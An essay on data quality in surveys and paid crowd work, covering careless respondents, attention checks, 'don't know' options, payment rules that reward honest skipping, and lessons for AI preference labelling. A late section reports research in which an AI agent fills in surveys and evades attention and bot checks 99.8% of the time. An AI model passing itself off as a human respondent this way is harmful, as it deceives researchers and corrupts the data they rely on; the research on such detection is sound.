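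A small share of careless respondents hardly affects the results for a sample of 60,000, but it can badly distort those for a small group within it. If 1% of those 60,000 people randomly answered a yes-or-no question about belonging to a rare minority, about 300 would be wrongly counted as members. In the 2022 survey, 839 people identified as transgender, and 29% of them had contradicted themselves at least once. Removing those people widened Biden's lead over Trump in the group's reported 2020 votes from 59 to 69 points.

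Weighting can make the problem worse by counting the least reliable respondents more heavily. In 2020, people who contradicted themselves on both topics had an average weight of 1.38, compared with 0.98 for people who never did, because many belonged to groups that are hard to recruit.

### Setting the bar

Researchers can combine several signs of carelessness, but they must decide how many signs justify removing a respondent. Raynes and Marlar, in *Data Quality Issues With Opt-In Panels*, report a 2023 Gallup experiment with 6,178 people from six opt-in panels. They recorded 20 possible warning signs, or flags, and tried four rules for removing respondents.

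| People removed | Share of sample |
|---|---|
| Ten or more flags | 1.0% |
| Six or more flags | 9.8% |
| Two or more flags | 43.6% |
| At least one of seven key flags | 45.9% |

Gallup compared the remaining answers with established benchmarks for 24 questions, including some on smoking and health coverage. The two strictest rules removed nearly half the sample and brought the results only slightly closer to the benchmarks. Losing that many people makes the margin of error about a third wider, so the small gain in accuracy may not be worth it.

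Either many of the people flagged were answering properly, or most of the error had other causes, such as who joins opt-in panels. Both are plausible. Under every rule, the people removed were somewhat more likely to be young, less educated, Hispanic or from the South. But when Gallup compared each group's answers with benchmarks for that group, no group was consistently less accurate than the others. For instance, the share of Hispanic respondents who said they had smoked at least 100 cigarettes was 14.6 points above their benchmark. On health coverage, Hispanic respondents matched their benchmark almost exactly, while white respondents were 7.2 points below theirs.

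Raynes and Marlar recommend using several indicators and removing only the most flagrantly inattentive respondents. This seems sensible for surveys, where excluding a respondent permanently removes that person's opinions.

### Asking people to pay attention

Preventing carelessness would avoid these losses, and a commitment request is an easy way to try. Respondents must agree at the start of the survey to give thoughtful or honest answers. The survey software company Qualtrics promoted this approach in *Improve data quality by using a commitment request instead of attention checks* (2022) and reported that it reduced quality problems by more than half compared with a control group.

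Two later experiments found no such benefit. Gallup randomly assigned about a third of its 2023 sample to be asked to commit to honesty and another third to be asked to commit to paying attention. It also told the second group that it would check their answers with statistical methods. Neither request significantly reduced careless responding in the sample as a whole or in any of the six panels. Each group had about 2,000 people, so the experiment would very likely have detected a fall of five percentage points in the share with two or more flags. The requests therefore probably had a small effect at most.

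Olbrich, Sakshaug and Lewandowski reached the same conclusion in *Evaluating methods to prevent and detect inattentive respondents in web surveys* (2024), which *Sociological Methods & Research* published in 2025. The version in Olbrich's thesis describes an experiment in the summer of 2023 with 5,520 smartphone users aged 16 to 25, from an American opt-in panel. Half had to tick a box pledging to think carefully, search their memory and take their time. The researchers found no effect of the pledge on attention check results, unanswered questions, time spent or identical answers throughout a grid.

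Earlier studies in Olbrich's review had more encouraging results. Conrad and colleagues (2017) found that people who received a commitment request were less likely to rush. Hibben and colleagues (2022) found fewer unanswered questions and more accurate reports of income, but also more people quitting the survey, mainly those who had refused to commit. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from unwilling people leaving rather than people trying harder. In the 2023 experiment, by contrast, people had to tick the box to continue, and a careless person could tick it without meaning it.

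Cibelli (2017) found that a pledge made some answers more accurate but led people to leave more of the difficult questions blank. Olbrich suggests that people who have promised to be accurate would rather give no answer than a wrong one. If so, a pledge might encourage people to use an opt-out when they cannot answer.

Warnings to respondents have had mixed results. Clifford and Jerit (2015) found that three out of four warnings improved performance on later attention checks. But a warning may only teach people to look out for checks, and they also found that asking for commitment could make highly educated people give more socially acceptable answers. Fuller, Simmering and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of attentiveness interventions on survey data*, likewise found that such measures had some effect on attention, but did not change common method variance, the part of the link between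 two answers that comes from the same person giving both in the same way.

In 2021, Blatte and Schaffner tested a prompt during the survey. They randomly chose some of the people who had contradicted themselves on policing and asked whether they had meant to support both proposals; 47% said no. A few pages later, 33% of those asked contradicted themselves again on abortion, compared with 35% of those not asked, and those asked spent no longer on later pages. With only a few hundred people per group, the experiment could have missed a fall of several points, but a large improvement is unlikely. The other 53% said they had meant both answers, which raises some doubt about whether all contradictors are inattentive.

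### Better ways to detect carelessness

The 2025 study was better at detecting careless respondents than at preventing carelessness. Olbrich and colleagues compared the usual attention check, an instruction to select a particular answer, with an instruction to leave the item blank. The blank version flagged 16.8 percentage points more people, and the researchers concluded that many respondents pass the usual version by chance.

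Random guessing cannot explain a gap of 16.8 points. With five options, a fifth of random clickers would pass the ordinary check, so 84% of the sample would have to be clicking at random. The required answer was "very much", so people who gave that answer to every item would have passed without reading. Some attentive people may also have failed the blank version because leaving an item empty felt like a mistake. The check that flags more people is therefore not necessarily more accurate.

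The researchers also ranked everyone by the time they spent on each screen, then grouped people whose speeds followed a similar pattern over the survey. They did not use the common industry rule of excluding anyone who finishes in less than a third of the median time, which would have removed only 11 of the 13,758 smartphone users in an earlier survey from 2022.

The survey included a set of yes-or-no statements about the US government, among them that it was trustworthy and that it was lying. In the fastest of the seven groups, which made up 15% of the sample, 27% of respondents gave the same answer to every statement, compared with only 4% in the slowest group. Two other groups sped up halfway through the survey, and 21% and 28% of their members gave the same answer to every statement. A single check near the start could easily have missed them. Identical answers are only a rough sign of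 carelessness, and the researchers also used them to choose the number of groups, so these differences probably overstate how well the method would work elsewhere.

Shortening the text had a larger effect than any of the requests or warnings. In Rettig and Blom's experiment, 79% of people followed the instruction when it stood alone, almost twice as many as when it came near the end of four paragraphs. Part of that difference arose because people had less to read before they reached the instruction. Rettig and Blom still recommend making texts shorter and clearer over removing people afterwards. A labelling organiser can do this with the instructions, but not with the model answers that raters compare, because length is part of what raters are judging.

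## The same tests on paid crowd workers

Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through an online platform, have more in common with preference raters than survey respondents do, because they work for money and somebody judges their work. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), the customer who posts a task can refuse to pay for a submission. Each refusal lowers the worker's approval rating, the share of past work that customers have accepted, and many tasks are open only to workers with a high rating. Researchers have run the same "don't know" experiment and the same attention checks on MTurk workers and on other people, and the comparisons give some idea of what changes when people answer questions as a job.

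### Does "don't know" hide knowledge?

The experiment grew out of a debate about how much Americans know about politics. Jeffery Mondak and colleagues argued that surveys underestimate this knowledge because, when unsure, some people guess while more cautious people who know just as much answer "don't know". Mondak therefore recommended multiple-choice questions without a "don't know" option, as in educational testing.

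In 2011, Robert Luskin and John Bullock ran two interviewer-led national survey experiments to test whether discouraging "don't know" answers brought out more knowledge. In a passage quoted in What People Know's *Don't Know means, apparently, Don't Know* (2011), they conclude that it made the public look only slightly better informed on open-ended questions and "spuriously" so on multiple-choice ones. The multiple-choice gain comes from lucky guesses. If 100 people with no idea of the answer pick one of four options, about 25 will be right. Sturgis, Allum and Smith had already reported in *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* (2008) that "don't know" answers concealed little partial knowledge.

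Gilljam and Granberg did find real views behind "no opinion" answers on nuclear power. But people can form an opinion when asked, which they can't do with a fact they never learned.

Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the “Don’t Know” Option*, repeated the experiment online with three groups. One came from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study (CCES), the survey that Blatte and Schaffner studied, under its earlier name. The others came from Google Surveys, which gave internet users short questionnaires, and from MTurk. Within each group, Brown and Pope randomly encouraged some people to say "don't know" and others to guess.

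The CCES and Google groups behaved like Luskin and Bullock's respondents, but the MTurk workers did not. The *Supplement for Mechanical Turk and the “Don’t Know” Option* covers 2,613 people, about 1,000 of them on MTurk, and reports the effect of encouraging people to guess. Its figures are averages per person over all the questions.

| Group | Change in "don't know" answers | Change in correct answers |
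|---|---|---|
| MTurk | −0.33 | +0.30 |
| CCES | −0.14 | −0.06 |
| Google Surveys | −0.12 | +0.03 |

MTurk workers who had been encouraged to say "don't know" got about 2.9 questions right, and encouraging workers to guess instead raised the score by roughly a tenth. With the margin of error, the gain could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.47 questions. The gain in correct answers was close to the drop in "don't know" answers. If all the extra correct answers replaced a "don't know", about nine in ten of the replacements were right, far more than luck would produce.

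The difference between MTurk and the CCES is less certain than it appears in the table. When Brown and Pope weighted the sample to resemble the population, the gap shrank from 0.36 to 0.20 correct answers, with a margin of error of about 0.31, so it was no longer statistically significant. It became significant again only after they also adjusted for age, sex, education and party. The gap between MTurk and Google Surveys was more robust, at 0.29.

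### Why the workers might differ

Brown and Pope attribute the difference to habit. They argue that attention checks and other quality controls teach MTurk workers to avoid errors, so workers say "don't know" even when they have a fairly good idea of the answer. Workers who have had work rejected and lost pay over a wrong answer may also see "don't know" as the safer choice, even in a survey that doesn't penalize errors.

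When encouraged to say "don't know", MTurk workers did so less often than the other groups, averaging 0.91 such answers against about 0.99 in the CCES group and 1.03 in the Google group. Workers who were unusually afraid of errors might be expected to do so more often. According to the supplement, MTurk workers stood out only when encouraged to guess. Brown and Pope's account could still hold if the workers knew more to begin with, because the same number of "don't knows" would then hide more knowledge. The scores offer some support for this. Workers scored slightly higher than people of the same age, sex, education and party in the other groups, though the differences were barely distinguishable from chance.

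Workers may also have been more likely to notice the sentence telling them to guess, because they are used to looking for traps in the small print. "Don't know" answers did fall more than twice as far on MTurk as elsewhere. All three groups might then have hidden knowledge, with only the workers responding strongly enough to reveal it. The other two samples are too small to rule this out. If nine in ten of the CCES group's 0.14 abandoned "don't knows" had become correct answers, the gain would have been about 0.13, which is just at the edge of that group's margin of error. The equivalent figure for Google Surveys is well inside its margin. Luskin and Bullock's own results count against the idea, but their respondents were talking to interviewers.

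Workers may also have looked the answers up. If they did this routinely, they would have scored higher under both instructions, but when encouraged to say "don't know" they did about as well as everyone else. However, workers told not to say "don't know" may have searched online instead of guessing, which would also explain why so many of the new answers were right. Scores alone cannot distinguish workers who knew an answer from those who searched for it, but timing each answer would help, as would asking questions whose answers are hard to find online.

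The difference between the groups is better established than the reason for it, but the reason matters to anyone organising preference labelling. If quality controls make workers hide what they know, an opt-out will lose more good answers among raters who have been through many such controls than among survey respondents. If workers were merely following the instruction, the wording of the opt-out matters more, because "skip if unsure" and "give your best guess" will produce quite different data from the same people. These tests also used factual questions, whereas a rater who weakly prefers one answer has nothing to look up and no error to fear, unless the organiser has planted a known-answer question.

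### Attention checks on practised workers

Researchers used to worry that MTurk workers would click through studies without reading because they were anonymous and unsupervised. In 2016, David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz published three online studies comparing MTurk workers with American psychology students. Each study included an instructional manipulation check, which tells readers to ignore the apparent question.

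| Check | Workers who passed | Students who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar format, 2013 | 95% | 39% |
| New content, same layout, 2014 | 96% | 26% |
| New layout, 2014 | 25.5% | 2.2% |

The first two checks hid their instruction in a large block of text and asked people to type a phrase into a box. An experienced worker could recognise that layout at a glance, so Hauser and Schwarz put the last check's instruction in a short introduction to some routine demographic questions. It asked people to mark the first two options of the next question, a list of political parties. Workers still did far better than students, but three quarters of the workers failed.

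The same study included a test with no right answer. Participants said how much they would pay for a cold drink on a beach, and the seller was either a run-down grocery shop or a fancy resort. People who read carefully should offer the resort more. The type of seller clearly affected the workers' prices but only weakly affected the students', which suggests that the workers were reading more closely. However, the difference between the groups was only just statistically significant, and the drink question dates from 1985, so some workers may have seen it before.

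The workers were probably more attentive than students, and some of their near-perfect scores probably came from recognising the format. We can't work out how much recognition helped from the drop from 96% to 25.5%, because the new check was also easier to miss for someone who had never seen an attention check.

Hauser and Schwarz admitted only MTurk workers with at least 100 accepted tasks and a 95% approval rating, as was usual at the time. They expected that less experienced workers would have done worse. Language also made a difference in an earlier comparison by Goodman, Cryder and Cheema (2013), where 71% of native English speakers passed an English-language check, compared with 29% of other people.

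More recent figures for MTurk are much worse. CloudResearch's *Ensuring Data Quality in Online Experiments* reports that 30% to 50% of participants on MTurk are inattentive, and that the pass rate on the company's own platform, Connect, is 85% to 90%. CloudResearch has an interest in that comparison, and a share of inattentive people is not quite the same measure as a pass rate. Still, the MTurk figure is hard to reconcile with the 95% from 2013 unless the workers, the checks or the entry requirements have changed a good deal.

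The change may be partly due to who is answering. The Association for Psychological Science reports in *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* that a researcher named Litman found social networks where people trade advice on getting into surveys, and Facebook posts offering MTurk worker accounts for sale. He concluded that much of what looked like bot activity came from people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the money. Those people would fail an attention check in English, and a developer buying English preference labels would be right to exclude them, but the check would be measuring language more than effort.

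### What a pass from an experienced worker is worth

*Are online experiment participants paying attention?* (2015), a post on the psychology blog Mind Hacks, discusses a paper that asked whether MTurk workers were more attentive than undergraduates. The post points out that if practised workers adapt to attention checks, experiments that use those checks to measure attention may no longer be reliable.

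Workers have good reason to learn to spot attention checks. Some researchers made payment depend on passing, so the check is the one item in a survey where a careless answer can lose a worker money. A worker who wants to earn quickly can skim for phrases such as "to show that you are reading" and slow down only there. Workers can develop this habit without meaning to be dishonest, because people learn which parts of a job get inspected, and a check that always looks the same is easy to recognize.

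The effect on the organiser's evidence is a matter of simple arithmetic:

odds of careful to careless after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of careful people ÷ pass rate of careless people)

Suppose there are four careful workers for every careless one, and careful workers pass the check 95% of the time. If careless workers pass 30% of the time, a pass raises the odds that a worker is careful from 4 to 1 to almost 13 to 1. If practice has taught careless workers to pass 85% of the time, a pass raises the odds only to about 4.5 to 1. That practice would also raise the whole group's pass rate from 82% to 93%, so an organiser who watched only the pass rate would think quality had improved.

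Hauser and Schwarz warned that long exposure to trick questions may make workers suspicious, so that they look for hidden meanings in ordinary wording. In preference labelling, a suspicious rater might mistake a real pair of answers for a test and look for a planted mistake, instead of judging which answer a normal reader would find more useful.

Known-answer questions are harder to spot than instructed checks, but only while the organiser keeps adding new ones. Workers will soon recognise a question they have seen before or discussed in a forum.

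### A pool that selects itself

A polling company that recruits from a random sample chooses whom to invite, whereas MTurk workers browse the available tasks, take the ones that seem to pay enough, and stop when they like. Customers then narrow the pool further by requiring workers to have a high approval rating.

Brown and Pope write that experience on MTurk has changed how workers respond, but the effect could also come from which workers stay. Their adjustments for age, sex, education and party, which leave the MTurk effect almost unchanged, cannot capture temperament. Careless or overconfident people collect rejections and lose access to tasks, or give up, while people who hate making mistakes stay. After a few years the remaining workers would be cautious even if they had learned nothing from the platform. Separating the two explanations would require following new workers over time,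 or randomly giving some of them a run of strict checks before the knowledge questions.

Whether raters' caution comes from experience may not matter to a developer who keeps the same raters for a year, but it should matter to one who recruits new raters every month, because new raters won't yet have the caution that comes from experience.

Choosing when to stop has a different effect, because some people label a handful of items and others label hundreds. If 80 of 100 raters label ten items each and the other 20 label 200 each, those 20 produce 4,000 of the 4,800 labels. If the heavy workers pay attention to 60% of their items and the occasional workers to 90%, the average rater is attentive 84% of the time, but only 65% of the labels are made attentively. An attention check given once to each person would estimate the 84% figure and so overstate the share of labels made attentively.

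The opposite could also be true, if the people who stay longest are good at the work. The organiser can't tell from a pass rate which case applies, so the number of checks needs to be proportional to the volume of work, for example a fixed number per hundred items.

Hauser and Schwarz cautioned that paying a bonus for completing longer surveys might keep people in them for longer than necessary. Leaving is the most useful opt-out for a rater who has stopped concentrating, but a rater who leaves early loses the bonus.

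Self-selection also affects how an organiser should test an opt-out. If the versions with and without a skip button appear as separate tasks, workers will choose between them, and those who dislike guessing may mostly choose the same one. The organiser therefore has to assign workers at random after they accept the job. Even then, more workers may quit one version than the other, so the organiser should report how many quit each.

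### Answers written by a model

Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, argued in 2025 that online researchers can no longer assume, as everything so far has, that a person is reading the check. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, he tested an AI agent that fills in surveys on its own. The abstract, part of which appears in Kiwiblog's *AI and online panels* (2025), lists instruction-following tasks, logic puzzles and questions designed to expose non-humans among the quality checks the agent faced. The agent evaded detection 99.8% of the time.

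If AI agents fail an attention check only 0.2% of the time, passing it is no evidence that a respondent is human. Suppose people pass 95% of the time, a rough rate borrowed from Hauser and Schwarz. In a sample of 950 people and 50 agents, the check would then remove about 48 people and, on average, 0.1 agents, raising the agents' share from 5% to 5.2%. Failing would be better evidence that a respondent is human, since people fail more often than the agents do.

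Westwood's critics have a strong case on the separate question of how many such agents exist. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish a person who gets help from a chatbot, an agent that completes a survey when someone gives it the link, and an agent that operates undetected inside a managed panel. Westwood showed that the second is possible. The third would need a credible account history and would have to pass the identity, device and behaviour checks that platforms such as Prolific run across many surveys. Rothschild and colleagues also object that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody can verify the figure independently. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific and another used to advise the company.

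Attempts to count AI-written answers in the field have given very different results. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a study in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a person probably had not written, compared with around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth company. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool, so an independent replication would be useful. If the pattern is right, the choice of supplier matters more than the choice of attention check.

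People who ask a chatbot for help may be a bigger problem than autonomous agents. In a pilot in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. The researchers offer this figure as an illustration, not a measurement, and copying has innocent uses, such as translating a question. But some answers were obviously machine-written. In the main study, the researchers added bot checks, which stopped only 0.2% of people. A human with a chatbot open in another tab will pass those checks easily. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use of language models in text-heavy crowd work at close to a third.

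Response times cannot reliably replace attention checks either. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested in 2026 that odd patterns in reaction times were a sign of bots in one of their Prolific datasets. Chetverikov replied in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (2026) that unusual times do not imply bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted that their markers could not establish the presence of bots, but maintained that the risk is real.

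Preference labelling involves a lot of text, and some projects ask raters to justify every choice in writing, which they can do with a chatbot. This harms the data differently from random clicking. If three raters judge independently and each picks the better answer 75% of the time, their majority is right about 84% of the time. If all three paste the comparison into the same chatbot and get the same verdict, and the chatbot is also right 75% of the time, their majority is right only 75% of the time. The developer then receives a model's preferences instead of the human ones it paid for, even though the raters agree perfectly and pass every instructed check.

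## Paying crowd workers to skip questions they are unsure of

Crowd workers who are paid only for answers earn more by guessing than by skipping. If a correct answer pays 5 cents and a wrong answer or a skip pays nothing, guessing between two options earns 2.5 cents on average. An "I'm not sure" button will not change that as long as pressing it pays less than guessing. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) worked out how to change the pay so that workers who are unsure are better off skipping.

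### Double or nothing

The organiser mixes known-answer questions into the job at random and bases a bonus on those alone. Workers can't tell which ones they are, so they have to treat every question as if it might count. The organiser also chooses a threshold, T, which is the lowest confidence at which an answer is worth having. Confidence means the worker's own estimate of the chance that the answer is right. On each known-answer question, a correct answer multiplies the bonus by 1/T, a skip multiplies it by 1, and a wrong answer multiplies it by 0:

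pay = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × T^G × (product of the multipliers)

Here G is the number of known-answer questions. In Shah and Zhou's example, T is 1/2, G is 3, the maximum is 80 cents and the minimum is zero. The bonus starts at 80 × 1/8 = 10 cents and doubles with each correct answer.

| Result on the three known-answer questions | Pay |
|---|---|
| All skipped | 10 cents |
| One correct, two skipped | 20 cents |
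| Two correct, one skipped | 40 cents |
| All correct | 80 cents |
| Any wrong | 0 |

If a worker has a bonus of 20 cents, a correct answer to the next known-answer question raises it to 40 cents, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero. At 60% confidence, answering is worth 24 cents on average, which is more than the 20 cents the worker keeps by skipping, but at 40% it is worth only 16 cents. In general, answering multiplies the expected bonus by p/T, where p is the worker's confidence and T is the confidence threshold (50% in this example), so the worker should answer only if p exceeds T. This rule doesn't depend on the size of the bonus, so workers can apply it to every question without keeping count.

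A threshold of 1/2 has no effect on questions with two options, because even someone with no idea has a 50% chance of being right. When Shah and Zhou asked workers whether photographs showed the Golden Gate Bridge, they set the threshold, T, at 2/3, so each correct answer raised the bonus by half. A choice between two model answers would also need a threshold above 1/2.

### Why one mistake costs the whole bonus

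Double or nothing pays less to people who guess at random or skip everything than a gentler rule would, though losing everything over a single mistake seems harsh. In the 80-cent example, a gentler rule could add up 26.7 cents for each correct answer, 13.3 cents for each skip and nothing for a wrong answer. As with double or nothing, skipping would be the better choice below 50% confidence. But somebody who guesses at random on two-option questions would earn 40 cents on average, as would somebody who skips everything. Under double or nothing, both would average 10 cents. With ten known-answer questions, the random guesser's average falls below a tenth of a cent under double or nothing but stays at 40 cents under the gentler rule.

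Under a condition Shah and Zhou call "no free lunch", a worker who attempts some of the known-answer questions and gets all of those wrong must receive only the minimum pay. Most organisers would want a much stricter condition, but Shah and Zhou prove that even with this one, double or nothing is the only rule that always makes it most profitable for workers to answer when their confidence is above the threshold and skip when it is below.

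The proof starts with a worker whose confidence is exactly T. Answering and skipping must be worth the same to this worker, or somebody slightly more or less confident would have a reason to make the wrong choice. So, for any question,

T × (pay if right) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped

Now suppose the minimum pay is zero, and a worker gets one question wrong and skips the rest. Every attempted answer is wrong, so the pay is zero. The right-hand side of the equation for any skipped question is therefore zero, and the two terms on the left must add up to zero. Since pay cannot be negative, both terms must be zero, so the worker would still earn nothing after answering that question correctly. Repeating this step for the remaining questions shows that one wrong answer makes the pay zero, however many other answers are right. If the worker has made no mistakes, the term for a wrong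 answer is zero and the equation becomes "pay if right equals pay if skipped, divided by T", which is the multiplication rule.

Good workers can still easily lose the bonus under this rule. Someone who answers every question and is right 90% of the time keeps it 73% of the time with three known-answer questions, but only 43% of the time with eight. Shah and Zhou assume that workers care about their average earnings. They justify this by noting that people on these platforms do tens or hundreds of small tasks a day, so good and bad luck soon even out.

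People who dislike losses more than they like gains would skip more often. *Prospect Theory Based Crowdsourcing for Classification in the Presence of Spammers* (Geng, Li and Varshney, 2019) applies a standard psychological model of such behaviour to this payment. With average values from earlier research on risky choices, its formula implies that a worker would skip unless about 75% sure when the threshold is 1/2, and unless nearly 90% sure when it is 2/3. These figures are calculated, not observed in workers, but they suggest that an organiser might get far fewer answers than planned. Shah and Zhou show how to adjust the payment for workers who value money differently, though the organiser would have to know how they value it.

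### Why an honest skip has to earn something

Someone who skips every question in the 80-cent example still earns 10 cents without providing any labels. An organiser might want to prevent this by paying only the minimum to anyone who gets none of the known-answer questions right. That would extend the "no free lunch" condition to just one more case, in which a worker skips all of those questions. Shah and Zhou prove that no payment rule can meet this stricter condition and still make honest skipping the best choice for every worker.

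An honest worker whose confidence is below the threshold on every question would skip them all and receive the minimum payment. But a rule that rewards good work has to pay more than the minimum for some set of answers, and a worker who guesses has at least a small chance of giving those answers, so guessing is the better choice. Even if every worker is confident about at least one question, no rule works unless the organiser already knows the answers to all the questions and so has little need to hire workers.

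Workers have to be paid for the skip itself, because a flat fee for taking part also goes to those who guess. Under the equation for a worker at the threshold, a skip must pay at least T times as much as a correct answer, counting only pay above the minimum. A stricter standard therefore makes skipping more expensive. In the 80-cent example, raising T from 1/2 to 3/4 raises the pay for skipping everything from 10 cents to about 34. Using eight known-answer questions instead of three would bring it down to 8 cents, but the organiser would have to find five more questions with reliable answers.

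Organisers who want workers to opt out honestly have to pay them for doing so. Otherwise workers must give up income to be honest, and those who need the money most have the strongest reason to answer anyway.

### Asking workers how sure they are

Shah and Zhou also designed a version that asks for a level of confidence. In the bridge task, workers chose between three levels, which changed the bonus as follows:

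| Level | If correct | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely sure | × 1.5 | × 0 |
| Moderately sure | × 1.4 | × 0.5 |
| Don't know | × 1 | × 1 |

With these numbers, a worker earns the most by choosing "don't know" when less than about 56% confident, "moderately sure" from there to about 83%, and "absolutely sure" above that. The organiser gets more information from each answer, and an honest mistake at the middle level halves the bonus instead of eliminating it. Shah and Zhou prove that this version is also unique, under a similar condition that requires minimum pay only when the worker marked every attempted answer "absolutely sure" and got them all wrong.

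Preference raters often record whether one answer is "slightly better" or "much better", which measures the size of the difference rather than the rater's confidence. A rater can be certain that an answer is slightly better, or suspect that it is much better without being able to check. An organiser who wants to know how confident raters are has to ask about that separately.

### Simulations and trials on Mechanical Turk

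Skipping removes bad answers but leaves fewer answers to combine. Suppose five workers answer a two-option question. Two know the answer and three guess. The majority is right unless all three guess wrong, so it is right 87.5% of the time. If the guessers skip, the majority is always right. But if none of the five knows the answer and they all skip, the organiser gets no label.

Shah and Zhou simulated this trade-off under five different assumptions about how workers' confidence varies. In each case, they compared the majority vote of workers who answered everything with that of workers who skipped questions when they were less than 75% confident. The majority vote consistently had fewer errors when workers skipped. The gain was largest when every worker either knew the answer or had no idea, as in the example. The results were similar when workers somewhat misjudged their own confidence.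 However, the simulated workers always skipped when they were supposed to, so the results don't show whether the payment would lead real workers to do the same.

For that, Shah and Zhou ran nine tasks on MTurk between June and October 2013. Workers identified bridges, dog breeds, flags, textures and heads of government, and typed out licence plates, blurred text and audio clips. Each task had three versions:

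- a conventional one without a skip option, which paid a fixed amount for each correct answer to a known-answer question
- one with an "I'm not sure" option and the double-or-nothing bonus
- one with several confidence levels and the matching bonus

Thirty-five workers did each version of each task, for a total of 945 worker-task pairs. All the workers had completed at least 100 earlier tasks and had a 95% approval rating, the same entry requirements that Hauser and Schwarz used for their attention checks.

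Among the questions that workers chose to answer, error rates were much lower in the two new versions than in the conventional one, partly because people skip questions they are likely to get wrong. Comparing the final labels is fairer. For the five multiple-choice tasks, Shah and Zhou produced these labels by repeatedly drawing between 3 and 11 workers at random and taking a majority vote. The skip version had a lower error rate than the conventional one in most cases, and in many of them it was at most half the conventional rate. Total cost was similar but usually slightly lower. Workers' comments were positive, and nobody complained about the risk of losing the bonus.

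Shah and Zhou call these trials preliminary. They don't think workers can be expected to fully understand an unfamiliar payment rule after encountering it once, for a few cents, and they doubt that moderate changes to the payments would have altered the results much. They expect the incentives to matter more once workers have been paid under a rule for a long time and started looking for ways to game it.

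The new versions in the trials changed the screen and the pay at the same time, so it is unclear whether workers skipped because of the bonus or would have skipped anyway if given a button and told to use it when unsure. A fourth version, with the button and ordinary pay, would have separated the two effects.

### Free choice at a flat rate

An experiment with flat pay partly fills this gap. *Metacognitively Wise Crowds* (Bennett, 2020) includes a study that Bennett published in 2018 with Aaron Benjamin, Percy Mistry and Mark Steyvers. They paid MTurk workers one dollar each for a session of about half an hour, regardless of their answers. The workers saw 100 two-option general-knowledge questions in blocks of 20. In each block, some workers chose which five questions to answer, while others answered five that the researchers picked at random. A second experiment added a group who could answer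 however many questions they felt they could answer well.

| Questions | Who chose them | Average worker's accuracy | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Researchers | 67% | 73.0% |
| Easy | Workers, 5 of 20 | 86% | 82.5% |
| Hard | Researchers | 49% | 46.0% |
| Hard | Workers, 5 of 20 | 54% | 58.5% |
| Easy, second experiment | Researchers | 69% | 78.5% |
| Easy, second experiment | Workers, 5 of 20 | 84% | 76.0% |
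| Easy, second experiment | Workers, any number | 83% | 82.0% |

Individual accuracy overstates the benefit of choice, because people choose easier questions. Majority accuracy covers all 100 questions, counting an unanswered one as half right, the average score for a coin flip, but it gives less clear evidence for choice. Choosing five in 20 questions improved majority accuracy in the first experiment. The second experiment did not repeat that gain, as the difference between free choice and assigned questions was too small to count as evidence of an improvement. A more sensitive measure, the average share of people who answered each question correctly, did favour free choice, at 76% against 69% for assigned questions.

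Letting workers choose their questions also left some unanswered. In the first experiment, nobody chose seven of the 100 easy questions. The free-choice group left no question unanswered, and its members answered 44 each on average, compared with 25 in the other groups, for the same one-dollar payment. A flat rate therefore need not lead to mass skipping, at least in a single short session, though people who label text every day for months may be less willing to do extra work.

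Nobody in the study earned more by skipping, yet people still chose questions they were more likely to get right. Some of the improvement in Shah and Zhou's trials may therefore have come from the option to skip rather than the payment. But in a later experiment, Bennett found that many workers still guess when they could skip without losing pay. He gave 35 workers 94 ordinary questions and six about things that do not exist, such as the main symptom of an invented disease. Every question had an opt-out, and pay was again flat. Workers skipped 8% of the ordinary questions and 43% of the impossible ones. When he repeated the experiment with 32 people, they skipped 4% and 26%. Both groups therefore answered most of the impossible questions, where any answer had to be wrong. Paying workers to skip could prevent many of these guesses, but none of these studies directly compared paid and unpaid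 opt-outs.

Workers who skipped more of the impossible questions were also more accurate on the ordinary ones. But keeping only workers who skipped all six impossible questions would exclude most of them. Only seven of the 35 workers did so, and only two of 32 in the repeat.

### When there is no correct answer to pay against

Shah and Zhou restrict their payment to questions with exactly one correct answer. Some preference comparisons qualify, such as a choice between two programs when only one runs, or between two summaries when one contains an invented date. The organiser could use double or nothing on these, provided the known-answer comparisons are as hard as the others. If the known-answer comparisons are all obvious, a rater who finds a pair difficult can work out that it doesn't count towards the bonus and guess without risk, so the payment would penalise only slips on easy pairs.

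When a question is a matter of taste, paying raters to match a fixed answer changes what they are trying to do. Someone who prefers the shorter of two replies, but suspects that the developer has marked the longer one as correct, can expect to earn more by choosing the longer one. The developer then collects guesses about its own preferences. Contracts that reward effort, such as those Liu and colleagues designed for preference raters, are meant to make people work harder, not to make them admit when they can't judge.

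To work around the missing answers, *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing people replies from two models, one known to perform better, and treating a preference for the better model's reply as a sign of careful judgement. This may work for weighting labels, since errors average out over many comparisons, but it would be a poor basis for double or nothing. If the stronger model writes the better reply in 80% of pairs, a perfect judge would disagree with the expected answer at least once in three pairs, and so lose the bonus, 49% of the time.

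Another approach is to pay raters according to how their reports relate to those of other raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes several older methods of this kind for getting truthful opinions when the truth is not available. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) extends the idea to pairwise comparisons, with a bonus and a penalty that make honest reporting a rater's best choice if the other raters are honest too. The proof assumes that comparisons broadly follow a common ranking, which is least plausible where groups of people want different things from a model. The proof also covers only truthful reporting of preferences, so an organiser would need a further argument to show that raters without a preference would skip.

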